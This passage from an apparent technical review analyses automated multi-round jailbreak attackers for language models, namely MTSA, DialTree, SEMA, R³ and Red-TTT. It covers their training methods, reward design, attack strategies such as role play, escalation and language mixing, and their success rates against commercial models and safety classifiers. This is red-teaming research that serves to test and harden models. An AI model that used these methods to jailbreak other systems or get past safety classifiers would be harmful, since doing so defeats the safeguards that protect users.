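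More encouragingly, the attacker seems to have become more varied with training. The diversity score of its round 3 messages rose from 0.601 after the first iteration to 0.692 after the third. The average harm score in that round also rose, from 3.22 to 3.49. (This assumes that Guo and colleagues measured both attackers against the same target.) Perez and colleagues had found that their most successful attacker was also the most repetitive. The diversity reward probably accounts for the difference, but nobody tested this by training an MTSA attacker without that reward.

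### What the thoughts add

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of their attacker's reasoning, which GOAT's designers did not do. They deleted the thoughts from the training conversations, trained a second attacker on the rest and compared it with the original. The second attacker drew replies that were much less harmful, and the researchers conclude that thinking makes the attack stronger.

MTSA reports the average harm score in each of five rounds, but only as a chart and without success rates. A higher average doesn't necessarily mean more successes. If the attacker's thoughts turned many flat refusals, which score 1, into vague answers that score 3, the average would rise a lot while the number of replies scoring 5 stayed the same.

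The comparison may also be somewhat unfair, because the attacker without thoughts learned from messages that a model had written with the help of thoughts. The reasons for many of those messages were therefore missing from its training data. An attacker trained on conversations planned without thoughts might do better. The result still suggests that thoughts help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

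A transcript from Guo and colleagues illustrates how the thoughts work. The trained attacker talked to Zephyr about a goal involving illegal drugs, and GPT-4o scored the four replies 1, 4, 4 and 5. After the first reply, the attacker wrote in its thought that the direct approach had failed, and it adopted a new role. Before the last message, it compared what the target had already provided with the goal, then asked about the missing part. A fixed script could also have changed roles, but it couldn't have included that last question, which depended on the target's earlier replies.

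### Weaker after the third round

The attacker's messages became less effective after the third round. Guo and colleagues let the final attacker continue for eight rounds and measured the average harm score of the replies in each. The score rose from 2.56 in round 1 to 3.49 in round 3, then fell to 2.84 in round 5 and 2.15 in round 8. The researchers write that performance drops beyond five rounds, but the score had already fallen by round 5.

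MTSA attributes the drop in scores in later rounds to its strategies, which are meant to succeed early, and to the attacker's inability to plan effectively over many rounds. The attacker's training conversations also stopped at five rounds, so it had no practice with longer ones. But part of the drop could come from which goals are left in later rounds. If a conversation ends as soon as the attack succeeds, only the goals on which the attacker has failed so far remain, and these are harder on average. Scores would then fall even if the attacker were as skilful in round 8 as in round 3.

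The decline is compatible with GOAT's rising success over the rounds, because GOAT counts conversations with at least one unsafe reply, and that count cannot fall as rounds are added. The MTSA figures suggest that after about five rounds a developer would do better to start a new attempt than to continue the old one.

### The effect on the target

Zephyr and Llama 2 both became much harder to attack. The table compares each model before training and after three iterations. The first row shows the final MTSA attacker's success rate in per cent. BeaverTails contains single-round safety questions, and CoSafe contains multi-round ones.

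| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA attacker (lower is safer) | 74.5 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 24.0 |
| BeaverTails (lower is safer) | 24.5 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 10.4 |
| CoSafe (lower is safer) | 41.2 | 18.8 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
| MT-Bench, general ability (higher is better) | 6.76 | 6.78 | 5.64 | 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval, general ability (higher is better) | 78.4 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 70.2 |
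| XSTest, wrong refusals (lower is better) | 0.283 | 0.231 | 0.340 | 0.252 |

Guo and colleagues also trained both models with MART and with HARM, the method from *Holistic Automated Red Teaming*. The MTSA attacker succeeded on 48.5% of goals against Zephyr after three iterations of MART, and on 52.5% after HARM. This comparison is biased towards MTSA because its targets had been trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. On BeaverTails and CoSafe, which are independent of the attacker, MTSA's lead was smaller but still clear. MART and HARM also reduced the models' general ability more than MTSA did.

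For a fairer test, the researchers attacked Zephyr with two methods not used in its training. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%, so Zephyr had learned to resist more than one particular attacker. But these attacks weren't entirely new to it, because Guo and colleagues had derived their four categories from existing multi-round attacks and cite both of these as examples. A strategy outside the four categories would be a harder test.

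The 23.5% also comes from an attacker that had never practised against the finished target, because the last training iteration updated both models from conversations between their previous versions. An attacker with another iteration of practice might find new weaknesses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed safety tests are a poor measure of how a model behaves in a changing environment.

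The evidence on over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, is contradictory. The standard test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones it should refuse. Guo and colleagues write that three iterations of training increased wrong refusals by 5.62%, which would be about 14 of the 250 safe prompts if they mean percentage points. But their XSTest scores, in the last row of the table, fell for both models, and a lower score is supposed to mean fewer wrong refusals. They don't explain the discrepancy, so it isn't clear whether the trained target refuses harmless requests slightly more or less often than before. Either way, the change seems small compared with the gain in safety.

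The researchers also trained the target with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a variant of DPO called IPO. In their chart, the MTSA target after three iterations best combined safety with helpfulness, which supports their choice of loss for the target.

### The cost in tokens

Writing new endings for conversations takes extra computation. Guo and colleagues counted the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) used by MTSA and by a baseline that trains the target on the last round only. The baseline used 1,792 tokens, all for training. MTSA used 1,176 for training and 982 for generating the new endings, a total of 2,158, or about 20% more than the baseline. They don't state the unit for these counts, but the percentage doesn't depend on it.

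The reported increase of 16.96% is the 366-token difference divided by MTSA's total. An increase should be measured against the baseline, which gives 20.4%.

More tokens don't necessarily mean more computation, because training on a token takes more computation than generating one. If the ratio were three to one, a common rule of thumb, MTSA would need about 16% less computation than the baseline. Generation can still be slow, and Guo and colleagues list the time it takes as one of the system's limitations. Their count also covers only the target's training. A developer who wants only the attacker would have to fine-tune it and draw three new samples of its data in each iteration, and the paper doesn't report how much computation these steps take.

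### The limits of the handmade examples

MTSA's attacker, like GOAT's, depends on strategies that people wrote, and training reduces this dependence less than one might expect. All 400 synthetic conversations come from a few handmade examples in four categories, and the second stage rewards the best messages that the attacker writes after training on these conversations. The diversity reward encourages the attacker to vary its wording and subject matter, but two role plays with different characters can score as diverse even if they exploit the same weakness in the target. MTSA is also harder to extend than GOAT, because adding a strategy means writing new examples and retraining the attacker.

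Guo and colleagues acknowledge that because their data rely on manual templates, the attacks cannot go beyond the coverage and quality of the initial dataset. They leave overcoming this limit to future work.

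## DialTree: reinforcement learning over branching dialogues

MTSA's attacker practised only on messages close to its handmade examples. DialTree-RPO, or DialTree for short, is an attempt to get further from the examples. The attacker tries several continuations at every point of a conversation, and training reinforces the ones that lead to a jailbreak. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and the software company Oracle, released the system in October 2025 and revised their paper in 2026. (They are not the team behind MTSA, whose first author is also called Guo.)

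### Fine-tuning on 397 dialogues

Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker, Llama 3.1 8B, on 397 conversations in which the attacker writes a thought before each message. They generated these conversations by having the open model Zephyr-7B-beta play both attacker and target, following MTSA's procedure. That procedure starts from handmade examples, so if the researchers followed it fully, people supplied the original patterns. In the abstract, the researchers promise exploration "without manually curated data", but in their reproducibility statement they call the 397 conversations "curated".

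The abstract's claim is more accurate for the second stage, reinforcement learning. There the attacker gets 500 goals and no example conversations, although people wrote 240 of those goals.

Fine-tuning weakens the attacker's own safety training, and the researchers report that without this step the attacker often refused to write attacks. Fine-tuning also teaches the attacker to write a marker, its thought, a second marker and then its message in every round. The software needs the markers to separate the private thought from the message it sends to the target.

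### Growing the tree

DialTree's conversations branch off from shared beginnings, so two of them may be identical until round 3 and differ only from there. If one succeeds and the other fails, this makes it easier to tell which message made the difference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker would hold independent conversations about the same goal, which would probably differ in every round. MTSA also reran conversations from a chosen round, but DialTree branches at every round.

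In round 1, the attacker writes four different pairs of thought and message for the goal. The target replies to each message, which gives four conversations. The software checks every reply for a jailbreak and ends any conversation where it finds one. In round 2, the attacker writes four continuations for each conversation that is still open, and the process repeats for at most five rounds in total. The attacker can read its earlier thoughts as well as the messages and replies.

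Without pruning, this tree would grow to 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations per goal, so the software prunes it in every round. It removes branches that are missing the thought or the message, and branches that no longer relate to the goal. If more than 32 remain, it keeps 32 at random. With that cap, the attacker writes at most 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340 messages per goal.

The off-topic filter is a natural language inference classifier, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The software gives it the goal and the attacker's new message, and drops the branch if the combined probability of "follows" and "neither" is below 0.9. This test is lenient, because a message on an unrelated subject neither follows from the goal nor contradicts it, so it should pass. But a stricter filter might remove the harmless-looking openings that multi-round attacks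 depend on.

Guo and colleagues write that filtering happens after the target replies, but their pseudocode filters before the reply. Filtering before the reply would use less compute, since the target wouldn't have to answer messages that the software would discard.

### One reward for a whole dialogue

Each conversation left at the end gets a single reward. It is 1 if HarmAug-Guard, a small safety classifier, gives at least one reply a harm score above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Unlike MTSA's attacker reward, this reward has no term for diversity.

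Training then uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the variant of reinforcement learning that Feng and colleagues also use. It turns the comparison between conversations about the same goal into a number called the advantage. Guo and colleagues describe it only in words, but *Not All Turns Matter* gives the usual formula for conversation *i* with reward *R*ᵢ:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

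As a small example, suppose the codeword test has two rounds and two branches at each point. The first opening message asks what sort of thing the codeword refers to, and the target hints at a wading bird. One continuation lists five birds, and the target reveals the word. The other bluntly demands the word, and the target refuses. The second opening message is a blunt demand, which fails. One continuation repeats the demand. The other asks about the word's meaning and gets the hint, but only in the final round, so the attacker can't follow up.

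The four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The successful conversation therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes everything the attacker wrote in the first conversation more likely and everything it wrote in the other three less likely.

In simplified form, training maximises

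*J* = average of min(ρ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρ)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*

The average is taken over all the attacker's tokens in the group's conversations. For each token, ρ is its probability under the updated attacker divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2, which limits the gain from a single update. For example, if a token in the successful conversation had a probability of 0.50, raising it above 0.60 brings no further gain. *D* measures how far the attacker has moved from a reference version of itself. DialTree penalizes this distance with a weight β of only 0.001, which restricts the attacker only weakly.

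The tree lets training credit an early message according to how often the conversations that grew from it succeeded. In the example, the opening question about meaning belongs to two conversations, with advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, so on balance training reinforces it. The opening demand belongs to two failed conversations, so training discourages it. Fewer conversations share a later message, so training can penalise it even when it was a good move. In the fourth conversation, the question about meaning was a good move that came one round too late, and training penalises it as much as the repeated demand.

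If all the conversations in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. A rare success has a large effect, since one success among 32 conversations would have an advantage of about 5.6. The need for some successes may be one reason to train the attacker against a weak target.

### Format unlearning and adaptive masking

During reinforcement learning, the attacker largely lost the output format it had learned in fine-tuning. The share of outputs missing a thought or a message rose from almost zero to over 70%. Guo and colleagues call this format unlearning. They suggest it happens because a negative advantage applies to every token in a failed conversation, including the format markers, which didn't cause the failure. Early in training, about 60% of conversations had negative advantages.

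Pruning may make the problem worse. It removes malformed branches from the group the attacker learns from, so training penalises the attacker for failing in the correct format but not for abandoning that format.

The researchers' remedy, adaptive masking, leaves the markers out of the update when a conversation's advantage is negative. The markers stay in for successful conversations, so training continues to reinforce them. The researchers compared adaptive masking with no masking and with static masking, which leaves the markers out of every update. They counted a conversation as malformed if any of its rounds was malformed, and measured the rates of malformed conversations before pruning.

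| Scheme | When training ignores the markers | Malformed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | Never | Nearly 100% within 40 training steps |
| Static masking | Always | Almost 100% after 60 steps |
| Adaptive masking | When the advantage is negative | Below 50% for most of training |

Without masking, the reward also collapsed to near zero, while with adaptive masking it rose steadily. The 50% rate is for whole conversations, which count as malformed if even one round is. If errors were independent, a 13% error rate per output would be enough to make about half of five-round conversations malformed.

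The static masking result is a problem for the researchers' explanation. Static masking removes all penalties on the markers, which should have prevented the collapse if those penalties were the whole cause, but it only delayed it. Training on the rest of the text presumably also shifts weights that the format depends on. If so, adaptive masking works mainly because it keeps rewarding the format in successful conversations, which repairs the damage whatever its source.

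A similar problem occurs in training on mathematics. According to *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), penalising wrong answers can make correct ones less likely too, since the two share useful steps. Its proposed solution is also selective. It reduces the penalty on the tokens in a wrong answer whose penalty would hurt the correct answers, rather than discarding the whole wrong answer, which would waste data.

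### From a 1B target to twelve others

The attacker trained against a single model with fixed weights, Llama 3.2 1B, which has about an eighth of the attacker's parameters. Guo and colleagues then tested the attacker on 200 goals from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, none of which appeared in training. For each goal, the attacker had one attempt of up to five rounds and wrote one message per round, without branching. As in the MTSA experiments, only a score of 5 from GPT-4o counted as a success.

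DialTree's average attack success rate over twelve targets was 81.5%, well above those of the rival methods that the researchers reran. The first version of the paper reported 85.3% over ten targets. The revised version adds two harder ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, so the lower average doesn't mean the attacker got worse. All twelve targets are from 2024 and 2025.

The researchers also tested the attacker as it was before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the ASR by 44.5 points on average, and these are the figures, in per cent, for eight of the targets:

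| Target | Fine-tuning only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.5 | 90.0 |
| o3-mini | 22.0 | 86.5 |
| Grok 4 | 7.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 81.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5 | 83.0 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the second stage, which the MTSA experiments did not do. The effect is large, and it is largest on the targets that the imitating attacker rarely succeeded against. With five attempts per goal, the trained attacker reached a 96.5% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.

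Guo and colleagues take the attacker's transfer from a 1B target to other models as a sign that it learned robust strategies rather than the quirks of one model. That seems reasonable, since quirks of a small Llama model would hardly explain a 71% success rate against Claude. The transfer also means that a developer can do most of the attacker's training against a model that costs little to run.

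But the attacks didn't transfer equally well to all targets. The published averages imply an ASR of about 55% on gpt-oss-20b, the lowest of the twelve. *Not All Turns Matter* suggests a possible reason. It found that attacks on Qwen2.5 7B could recover after an early refusal, while attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. An attacker has little incentive to learn a careful opening if it can still succeed against its training target after a clumsy one. The DialTree experiments don't include an attacker trained against a larger or stricter target, so they don't show how much training against the small one reduces performance.

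The researchers limited most targets to 150 tokens per reply, or somewhat over 100 words. A score of 5, which counts as a success, therefore shows that the target went along with the request, but a reply that short can't contain much detailed instruction.

DialTree's attacker also did well against targets with a separate safety classifier that checks both the incoming message and the reply. Adding Llama Guard 3 to Llama 3.1 8B lowered its ASR only from 81.5% to 76.5%, while the ASR of the attacker with fine-tuning alone fell from 51% to 20%. Adding ShieldGemma to Gemma 2 9B cost DialTree's attacker more points than the fine-tuned one, with ASR falling from 83% to 61.5% and from 50.5% to 37.5%, respectively. With a classifier in place, an attack succeeded only if the classifier rated the reply safe and GPT-4o rated it fully harmful, so some successes may be false alarms by GPT-4o.

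### Pruning, branching and width

Guo and colleagues retrained the attacker with one part removed at a time to find out which parts of the system matter. They used a smaller setting, with 200 training goals and two branches at each point instead of four. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.5 | 86.5 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
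| Malformed branches kept | 62.5 | 75.5 | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Off-topic branches kept | 61.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Both kept | 47.0 | 69.5 | 37.0 | 51.2 |
| Independent conversations, no tree | 59.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 | 66.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.0 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 53.2 |

Without the two filters, the average falls by 25 points, to slightly below that of the attacker with no reinforcement learning. A tree without filters is also worse than no tree. This makes sense because every branch that follows a bad message includes it. A malformed message in round 1 can spoil half of a two-way tree but only one conversation in a set of independent ones.

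The tree itself adds 9.8 points on these three targets and about 8.5 on the ten targets in a fuller comparison. The attacker trained with the tree did better on nine of the ten and equally well on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tree may also have required less computation. With two branches per point and five rounds, the attacker writes at most 62 messages per goal, because the conversations share their beginnings. Holding 32 separate five-round conversations would take 160 messages.

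This 9.8-point gain is less certain than the 25-point gain from pruning, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers trained DialTree five times with different random seeds, and among the closed models the standard deviation of the ASR between runs ranged from 3.0 points on GPT-4.1 mini to 10.8 on Grok 4. They conclude that training is stable. Yet the 9.8 points could easily include some luck if each version was trained only once, and they report no repeated runs for the version without a tree. The agreement across ten targets is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two attackers faced all of them and a lucky training run would improve the results everywhere.

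The result of a single run can be far off. Against Grok 4, the attack success rate was 75% in the main experiment but averaged 90.4% over the five runs, and even the attacker from the smaller setting reached 89.5%.

The ASR rose steadily as the number of branches per point increased from one to two and then four. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 conversations per goal raised the ASR against Mistral 7B from 71.5% to 86.5%. The method doesn't seem to depend on GRPO in particular, since the ASR averaged 73.8% over the three targets with DAPO, a related algorithm. A smaller attacker, Llama 3.2 3B, was weaker overall but still gained between 18 and 25 points from reinforcement learning.

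Adding training goals helped only up to a point. Going from 100 goals to 200 improved the attacker on all three targets tested, but with 500 goals its ASR against GPT-4o fell from 77.5% to 51%, and with 1,200 it was 59.5%. Guo and colleagues suspect that the larger sets contain noisy or less useful goals. The attacker may also have trained for too long, since more goals meant more updates if every run made the same number of passes through its goals. Neither explanation accounts for the main experiment, which used 500 goals with four branches and reached 86% against GPT-4o.

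### Why seven rounds did worse than five

The researchers also varied the depth of the tree from one round to seven. The ASR rose on all three targets up to five rounds and declined slightly at seven. Extra rounds can't lower a given attacker's ASR, so unless the dip is chance, training with seven rounds must have produced a worse attacker.

Guo and colleagues blame the reward, which is sparse and arrives late. A seven-round conversation contains seven thoughts and seven messages but receives a single reward of 1 or 0. The longer the conversation, the harder it is to tell from that reward how much any one thought or message contributed.

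*Not All Turns Matter* measures this by deleting one earlier round at a time from finished conversations, keeping the attacker's last message and having the target answer it again. In successful conversations, 52.9% of the deleted rounds were redundant, meaning that the jailbreak worked without them. In failed conversations, deleting a round made no difference in 94.1% of cases. Under a single reward, training reinforces the redundant messages as strongly as the decisive ones and penalises many messages that did not cause the failure.

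Those figures probably overstate the waste. The test measures a round's effect on the target, but the attacker can also learn from a round. In the original codeword test, the attacker learned from the refusal in round 1 that a direct demand wouldn't work. Deleting that round would hardly change the target's answer in round 3, so it would be counted as redundant. And if two rounds had the same effect on the target, deleting either one would make no difference, so both would be counted as redundant even though the attack needed one of them.

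The cap on the tree may also have caused the dip. With two branches at each point, five rounds give at most 2⁵ = 32 conversations, the size of the group. Seven rounds would give up to 128, so if the limits stayed the same, the software would have had to discard up to three quarters of them at random, and the attacker would have learned from a smaller share of the tree. The decline was slight and the runs vary, so the evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

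Later systems have tried to give each round its own credit. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, have the judge score the reply in every round. The advantage of a message then has one part for how its immediate reply compares with the same round of the other conversations, and another for how the remaining rounds compare:

*A*ᵢₜ = *I*ᵢₜ + α*F*ᵢₜ

Here *I*ᵢₜ is the immediate part for round *t*, *F*ᵢₜ is the future part, and α sets the weight of the future part. A message no longer gets credit for rewards that came before it. In a second variant, the spread of scores within the group sets both weights. Both variants had average success rates near 98% over four targets when the attacker had three attempts, so Park and colleagues conclude that scoring by round matters and the exact weighting does not.

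Their method needs a judge that can recognise partial progress. With the strict judge from the codeword test, the late question about meaning would still receive no reward.

*Not All Turns Matter* presents TRACE, which keeps the single final reward but divides it unevenly among rounds. After a success, the largest shares go to the rounds whose deletion would have reduced the harm most. After a failure, the largest penalties go to messages that were too openly harmful for their place in the conversation, too tame for it, or far from the goal. TRACE's ASR was about 25% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best earlier reinforcement-learning attacker. Tree search can also be used to divide the reward, as in *AT²PO* (2026), a method for training AI agents in which the tree passes the final reward back to individual rounds. DialTree does this only incidentally, through the shared beginnings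 of its conversations.

### Did the attacker go beyond its examples?

Guo and colleagues read the trained attacker's conversations and list ten strategies they consider new compared with the fine-tuning data. These include fictional framing, gradual escalation, asking for missing pieces one at a time, mixing languages, and expressing disappointment to pressure the target.

Some of these strategies are not entirely new. Fictional framing resembles role play, one of MTSA's four categories, and asking for missing pieces resembles MTSA's query decomposition. If the 397 conversations followed MTSA's procedure, the attacker had probably seen similar strategies in them. Mixing languages has no obvious counterpart in MTSA, so it is better evidence of exploration. In one published conversation, the attacker switched to mixing languages in round 4, after its earlier approach had stalled.

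The list of strategies comes from manual reading, with no counts of how often each one appeared before and after reinforcement learning. The attacker may therefore have discovered a strategy during training, or it may have used it occasionally from the start and learned that it works. The second case would still be useful to a developer, because training would reveal which of the attacker's many possible approaches a target is weak against. But the reward ignores diversity, so the attacker could end up using only a few strategies.

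### The missing test of the thoughts

DialTree trains the attacker's thoughts directly. The attacker's action in each round consists of a thought and a message, and the advantage applies to both. A thought that precedes a success therefore becomes more likely, even if the message would have worked without it.

The appendix reports extra experiments on the reward model, the fine-tuning stage, the number of goals and the choice of attacker, among other things, but none in which the attacker works without thoughts. Training collapsed in the masking experiment when the attacker stopped writing thoughts and messages in the right format, but this doesn't show whether thinking helps, because the software discards any branch without a thought, however good its message. A proper test would require fine-tuning a second attacker on the same 397 conversations with the thoughts removed, changing the filter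 to accept messages alone, and then running the same reinforcement learning.

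## SEMA, and what an attacker gains from seeing the target's replies

MTSA and DialTree both train an attacker to read each reply before writing its next message. Feng and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester, tested whether a multi-round attacker needs to do this. Their attacker, SEMA, receives a goal and writes up to seven messages in one go. The software sends them to the target in order, whatever the target replies.

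Writing the messages in advance keeps the search small, because the attacker doesn't have to learn how to respond to every possible reply. The attacker can still exploit replies it hasn't read. In the codeword test, it could ask in round 2 what sort of thing the word refers to, and in round 3 ask the target to name the thing it has just described. This works if the target gives any good hint in round 2, but if the target refuses, the third message makes no sense.

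### Fine-tuning on its own output

SEMA starts without example conversations. This hinders reinforcement learning because well-aligned models often refuse to write attacks and weaker ones often get the format wrong, so few answers earn a reward. Feng and colleagues therefore start the attacker's answer with a bare list number, and the model tends to continue the list instead of refusing.

They collected ten of these lists for each of 416 AdvBench goals and fine-tuned the model on all 4,160 without filtering or correcting them. The model wrote almost all of this training data itself, so fine-tuning mainly changes how willing it is to attack and the format it uses, without restricting its ideas. People did supply one broad idea by instructing the model to get the same answer less directly.

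This stage took about ten minutes. Without it, a Llama 3.2 3B attacker kept refusing throughout reinforcement learning and learned no attacks.

### Intent drift

The second stage uses GRPO, as DialTree does. For each goal, the attacker writes 28 series of messages, the software sends each series to Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 mini scores the final reply.

Feng and colleagues designed the reward to prevent intent drift, in which a conversation shifts from the attacker's goal to a related but harmless topic. In their example, a conversation meant to obtain hacking instructions ends with a discussion of the ethics of hacking. The target has no reason to refuse that discussion, so a judge that only checks for refusals counts the attack as a success.

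Drift can also mislead the judge in the codeword test. Suppose the codeword is "heron". The target turns the conversation to birds, and the attacker goes along with this and asks which birds live in wetlands. The target lists ducks, egrets and herons. The judge searches for "heron", finds it and records a leak, although the target has revealed nothing about its codeword.

SEMA's evaluator gives the final reply three scores between 0 and 1. Intent alignment *a* measures whether the reply answers the original goal, compliance risk *c* measures how harmful its content is, and *d* is its level of detail. The reward is

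*R* = ½ · *a* · (*c* + *d*)

Because alignment multiplies the other two scores, a detailed answer to the wrong question gets a very low reward. The researchers give the evaluator a sample grading in which a reply about the ethics of hacking scores 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail. The average of risk and detail is 0.5, but multiplying it by alignment reduces the reward to 0.05. The attacker gets a separate point for numbering its messages correctly, to encourage it to keep the format.

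DialTree handles drift by discarding off-topic messages during training. SEMA's reward depends only on how the conversation ends, so the attacker can open with harmless questions without lowering its reward.

Without the alignment score, SEMA's average ASR on AdvBench fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though targets refused less often. An attacker rewarded only for avoiding refusals learned to ask harmless questions, which no target refused and which never achieved a goal.

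Drift can also distort comparisons between attackers. The table gives success rates, in per cent, against GPT-4.1 mini on AdvBench, as scored by two judges. The first searches the final reply for refusal phrases. The second, GPT-4o mini, checks whether the reply is harmful and satisfies the request.

| Attacker | No refusal phrase | Request satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 99.6 | 13.3 |
| GOAT | 99.6 | 31.9 |
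| Crescendo | 98.5 | 48.5 |
| SEMA | 99.1 | 83.3 |

The first judge's scores don't distinguish these attackers. Drift probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the columns, because the second judge also rejects vague replies.

### SEMA's success rates

Feng and colleagues report in their abstract that SEMA had an average ASR of 80.1% on AdvBench with one attempt per goal. The average covers Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The next table compares SEMA with other attackers on AdvBench and on 159 HarmBench goals, with a different judge for each set. The last two rows show results for the same kind of open-loop attacker, trained on its own attacks with supervised fine-tuning or DPO instead of GRPO.

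| Attacker | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 80.1 | 75.0 |
| ADV-LLM (trained, single prompt) | 46.2 | 55.1 |
| Crescendo | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle (scripted) | 39.4 | 37.5 |
| X-Teaming | 36.0 | 37.3 |
| GOAT | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning variant | 31.0 | 24.6 |
| DPO variant | 23.3 | 26.8 |

SEMA trained on 80% of the AdvBench goals, but its success rate was similar on the remaining 20% and almost as high on HarmBench. It also transferred to GPT-4o, with success rates of 82.5% on AdvBench and 76.7% on HarmBench. The two variants' low scores suggest that most of SEMA's strength comes from reinforcement learning rather than from writing messages in advance.

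OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was much harder to attack. A version of SEMA built on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded on 36.0% of AdvBench goals, compared with 21.2% for Crescendo. On HarmBench, both attackers had a 15.1% success rate under the strictest judge. Under the HarmBench classifier, SEMA's rate was 39.0% and Crescendo's was 35.2%.

### Adaptive attackers that could not adapt

These results don't show that open-loop attackers are better than adaptive ones, because the adaptive attackers couldn't adapt to the targets in the test. Crescendo and GOAT held their conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, and X-Teaming held its with GPT-4o. Feng and colleagues then extracted the attackers' messages and replayed them to every target. The messages Crescendo sent to Llama, for example, had been adapted to GPT-4.1 mini's replies.

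GPT-4.1 mini also received a replay, but its answers vary from run to run, so a replayed message may not fit the new reply. In the codeword test, for example, a list of five wading birds would be useless if the target's hint on the second run was about the word's length. The attackers also differed in training as well as adaptation, since SEMA was trained with reinforcement learning while Crescendo, GOAT and X-Teaming relied on prompting.

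The judge read only the last reply, which disadvantages attackers that succeed earlier. X-Teaming's ASR against GPT-4o on AdvBench rose from 35.8% to 42.5% when the researchers used the attack that its own judge had marked as successful.

They also had the same judge reread X-Teaming's successful conversations, and it changed 15.1% of them to failures. An attacker that stops at the first favourable verdict benefits from the judge's random errors.

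SEMA shows that an attacker can often succeed without reading the target's replies. The experiment doesn't include a similarly trained attacker that reads them, so how much an attacker would gain by doing so is still unknown.

### Rounds, training targets and variety

Feng and colleagues trained a 3B attacker with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten messages. It did best with seven and worse with ten, and they suspect that a model this small can't reliably write ten good messages. DialTree did best with five rounds.

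SEMA also varied the training target, which DialTree did not. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3.2 3B as the target, the 3B attacker's ASR rose from 67.5% to 79.0% on AdvBench and from 54.5% to 73.2% on HarmBench. SEMA concludes that a stronger training target produces a better attacker. But it also sampled 28 attacks per goal with the larger target and only eight with the smaller one, so part of the gain may come from the extra samples.

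The attacker's own size mattered less. Against the larger training target, ASR on AdvBench was 79.0% with a 3B attacker, 80.1% with 8B and 84.6% with 14B.

A single trained SEMA attacker tends to repeat one style and to use every round it is allowed, even after the target has complied. Separate training runs produced different styles, so a developer could train several attackers for more variety.

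### Remembering what the target forgets

Two papers from October 2026 make heavier use of feedback. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask what an adaptive attacker should remember from a failed message. Their system, R³, uses a prompted attacker. After each reply, an evaluator gives a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score isn't higher than the best so far, the software normally deletes the message and the reply from the history it sends to the target. A separate model adds the failure and its cause to a short summary, and the attacker writes its next message from this summary instead of the full transcript.

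In the codeword test, the target would start round 2 with no record of refusing the blunt demand, while the attacker would still have a record that the demand had failed. Crescendo also deletes refused exchanges, but Novikova and colleagues point out that its attacker loses the record too.

On 90 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, R³ succeeded on 24.4% with one attempt and 42.2% with five, while the best of Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack reached 15.6% with five. Each method could make at most 20 target queries per attempt, counting deleted ones. R³ with a smaller attacker reached 36.7%, so its advantage doesn't depend on a stronger attacker model. The targets were all older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.

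The researchers then removed parts of R³ under the same query limit:

| Failed rounds deleted? | What the attacker keeps about failures | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Summary | 51.1% |
| Yes | Evaluator's explanation | 48.3% |
| Yes | Nothing | 36.1% |
| No | Summary | 35.6% |

The attacker did better only when failed attempts were deleted from the target's history but kept in its own. This is better evidence that feedback helps than the SEMA comparison, because the attacker model and the query limit stayed the same. Still, each figure is the average of two small tests, one with 15 goals and one with 90. A single goal in the smaller test changes the average by 3.3 points, so the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance.

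The risk score was a poor measure of progress. Attempts that had reached a best score of 80 or above without succeeding later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those with a best score between 40 and 60. The deletion rule explains part of this, because a very high score is hard to beat and the attacker then uses its remaining queries on messages that are rejected.

R³ was also prone to drift. In some failed attempts, the attacker kept redirecting the conversation, and the summary recorded the new topic as the productive direction, which preserved the recent progress but lost the original goal.

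### Updating the attacker during a test

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to change the attacker's weights while it pursues a single goal. The attacker writes single prompts, so the experiment tests the value of feedback but not of conversation. In each batch, the attacker writes eight prompts, the target answers them, and the software scores the answers and updates the attacker once. After 15 batches, the attacker has used 120 prompts. The updates affect only a small set of added weights, which the software resets before the next goal.

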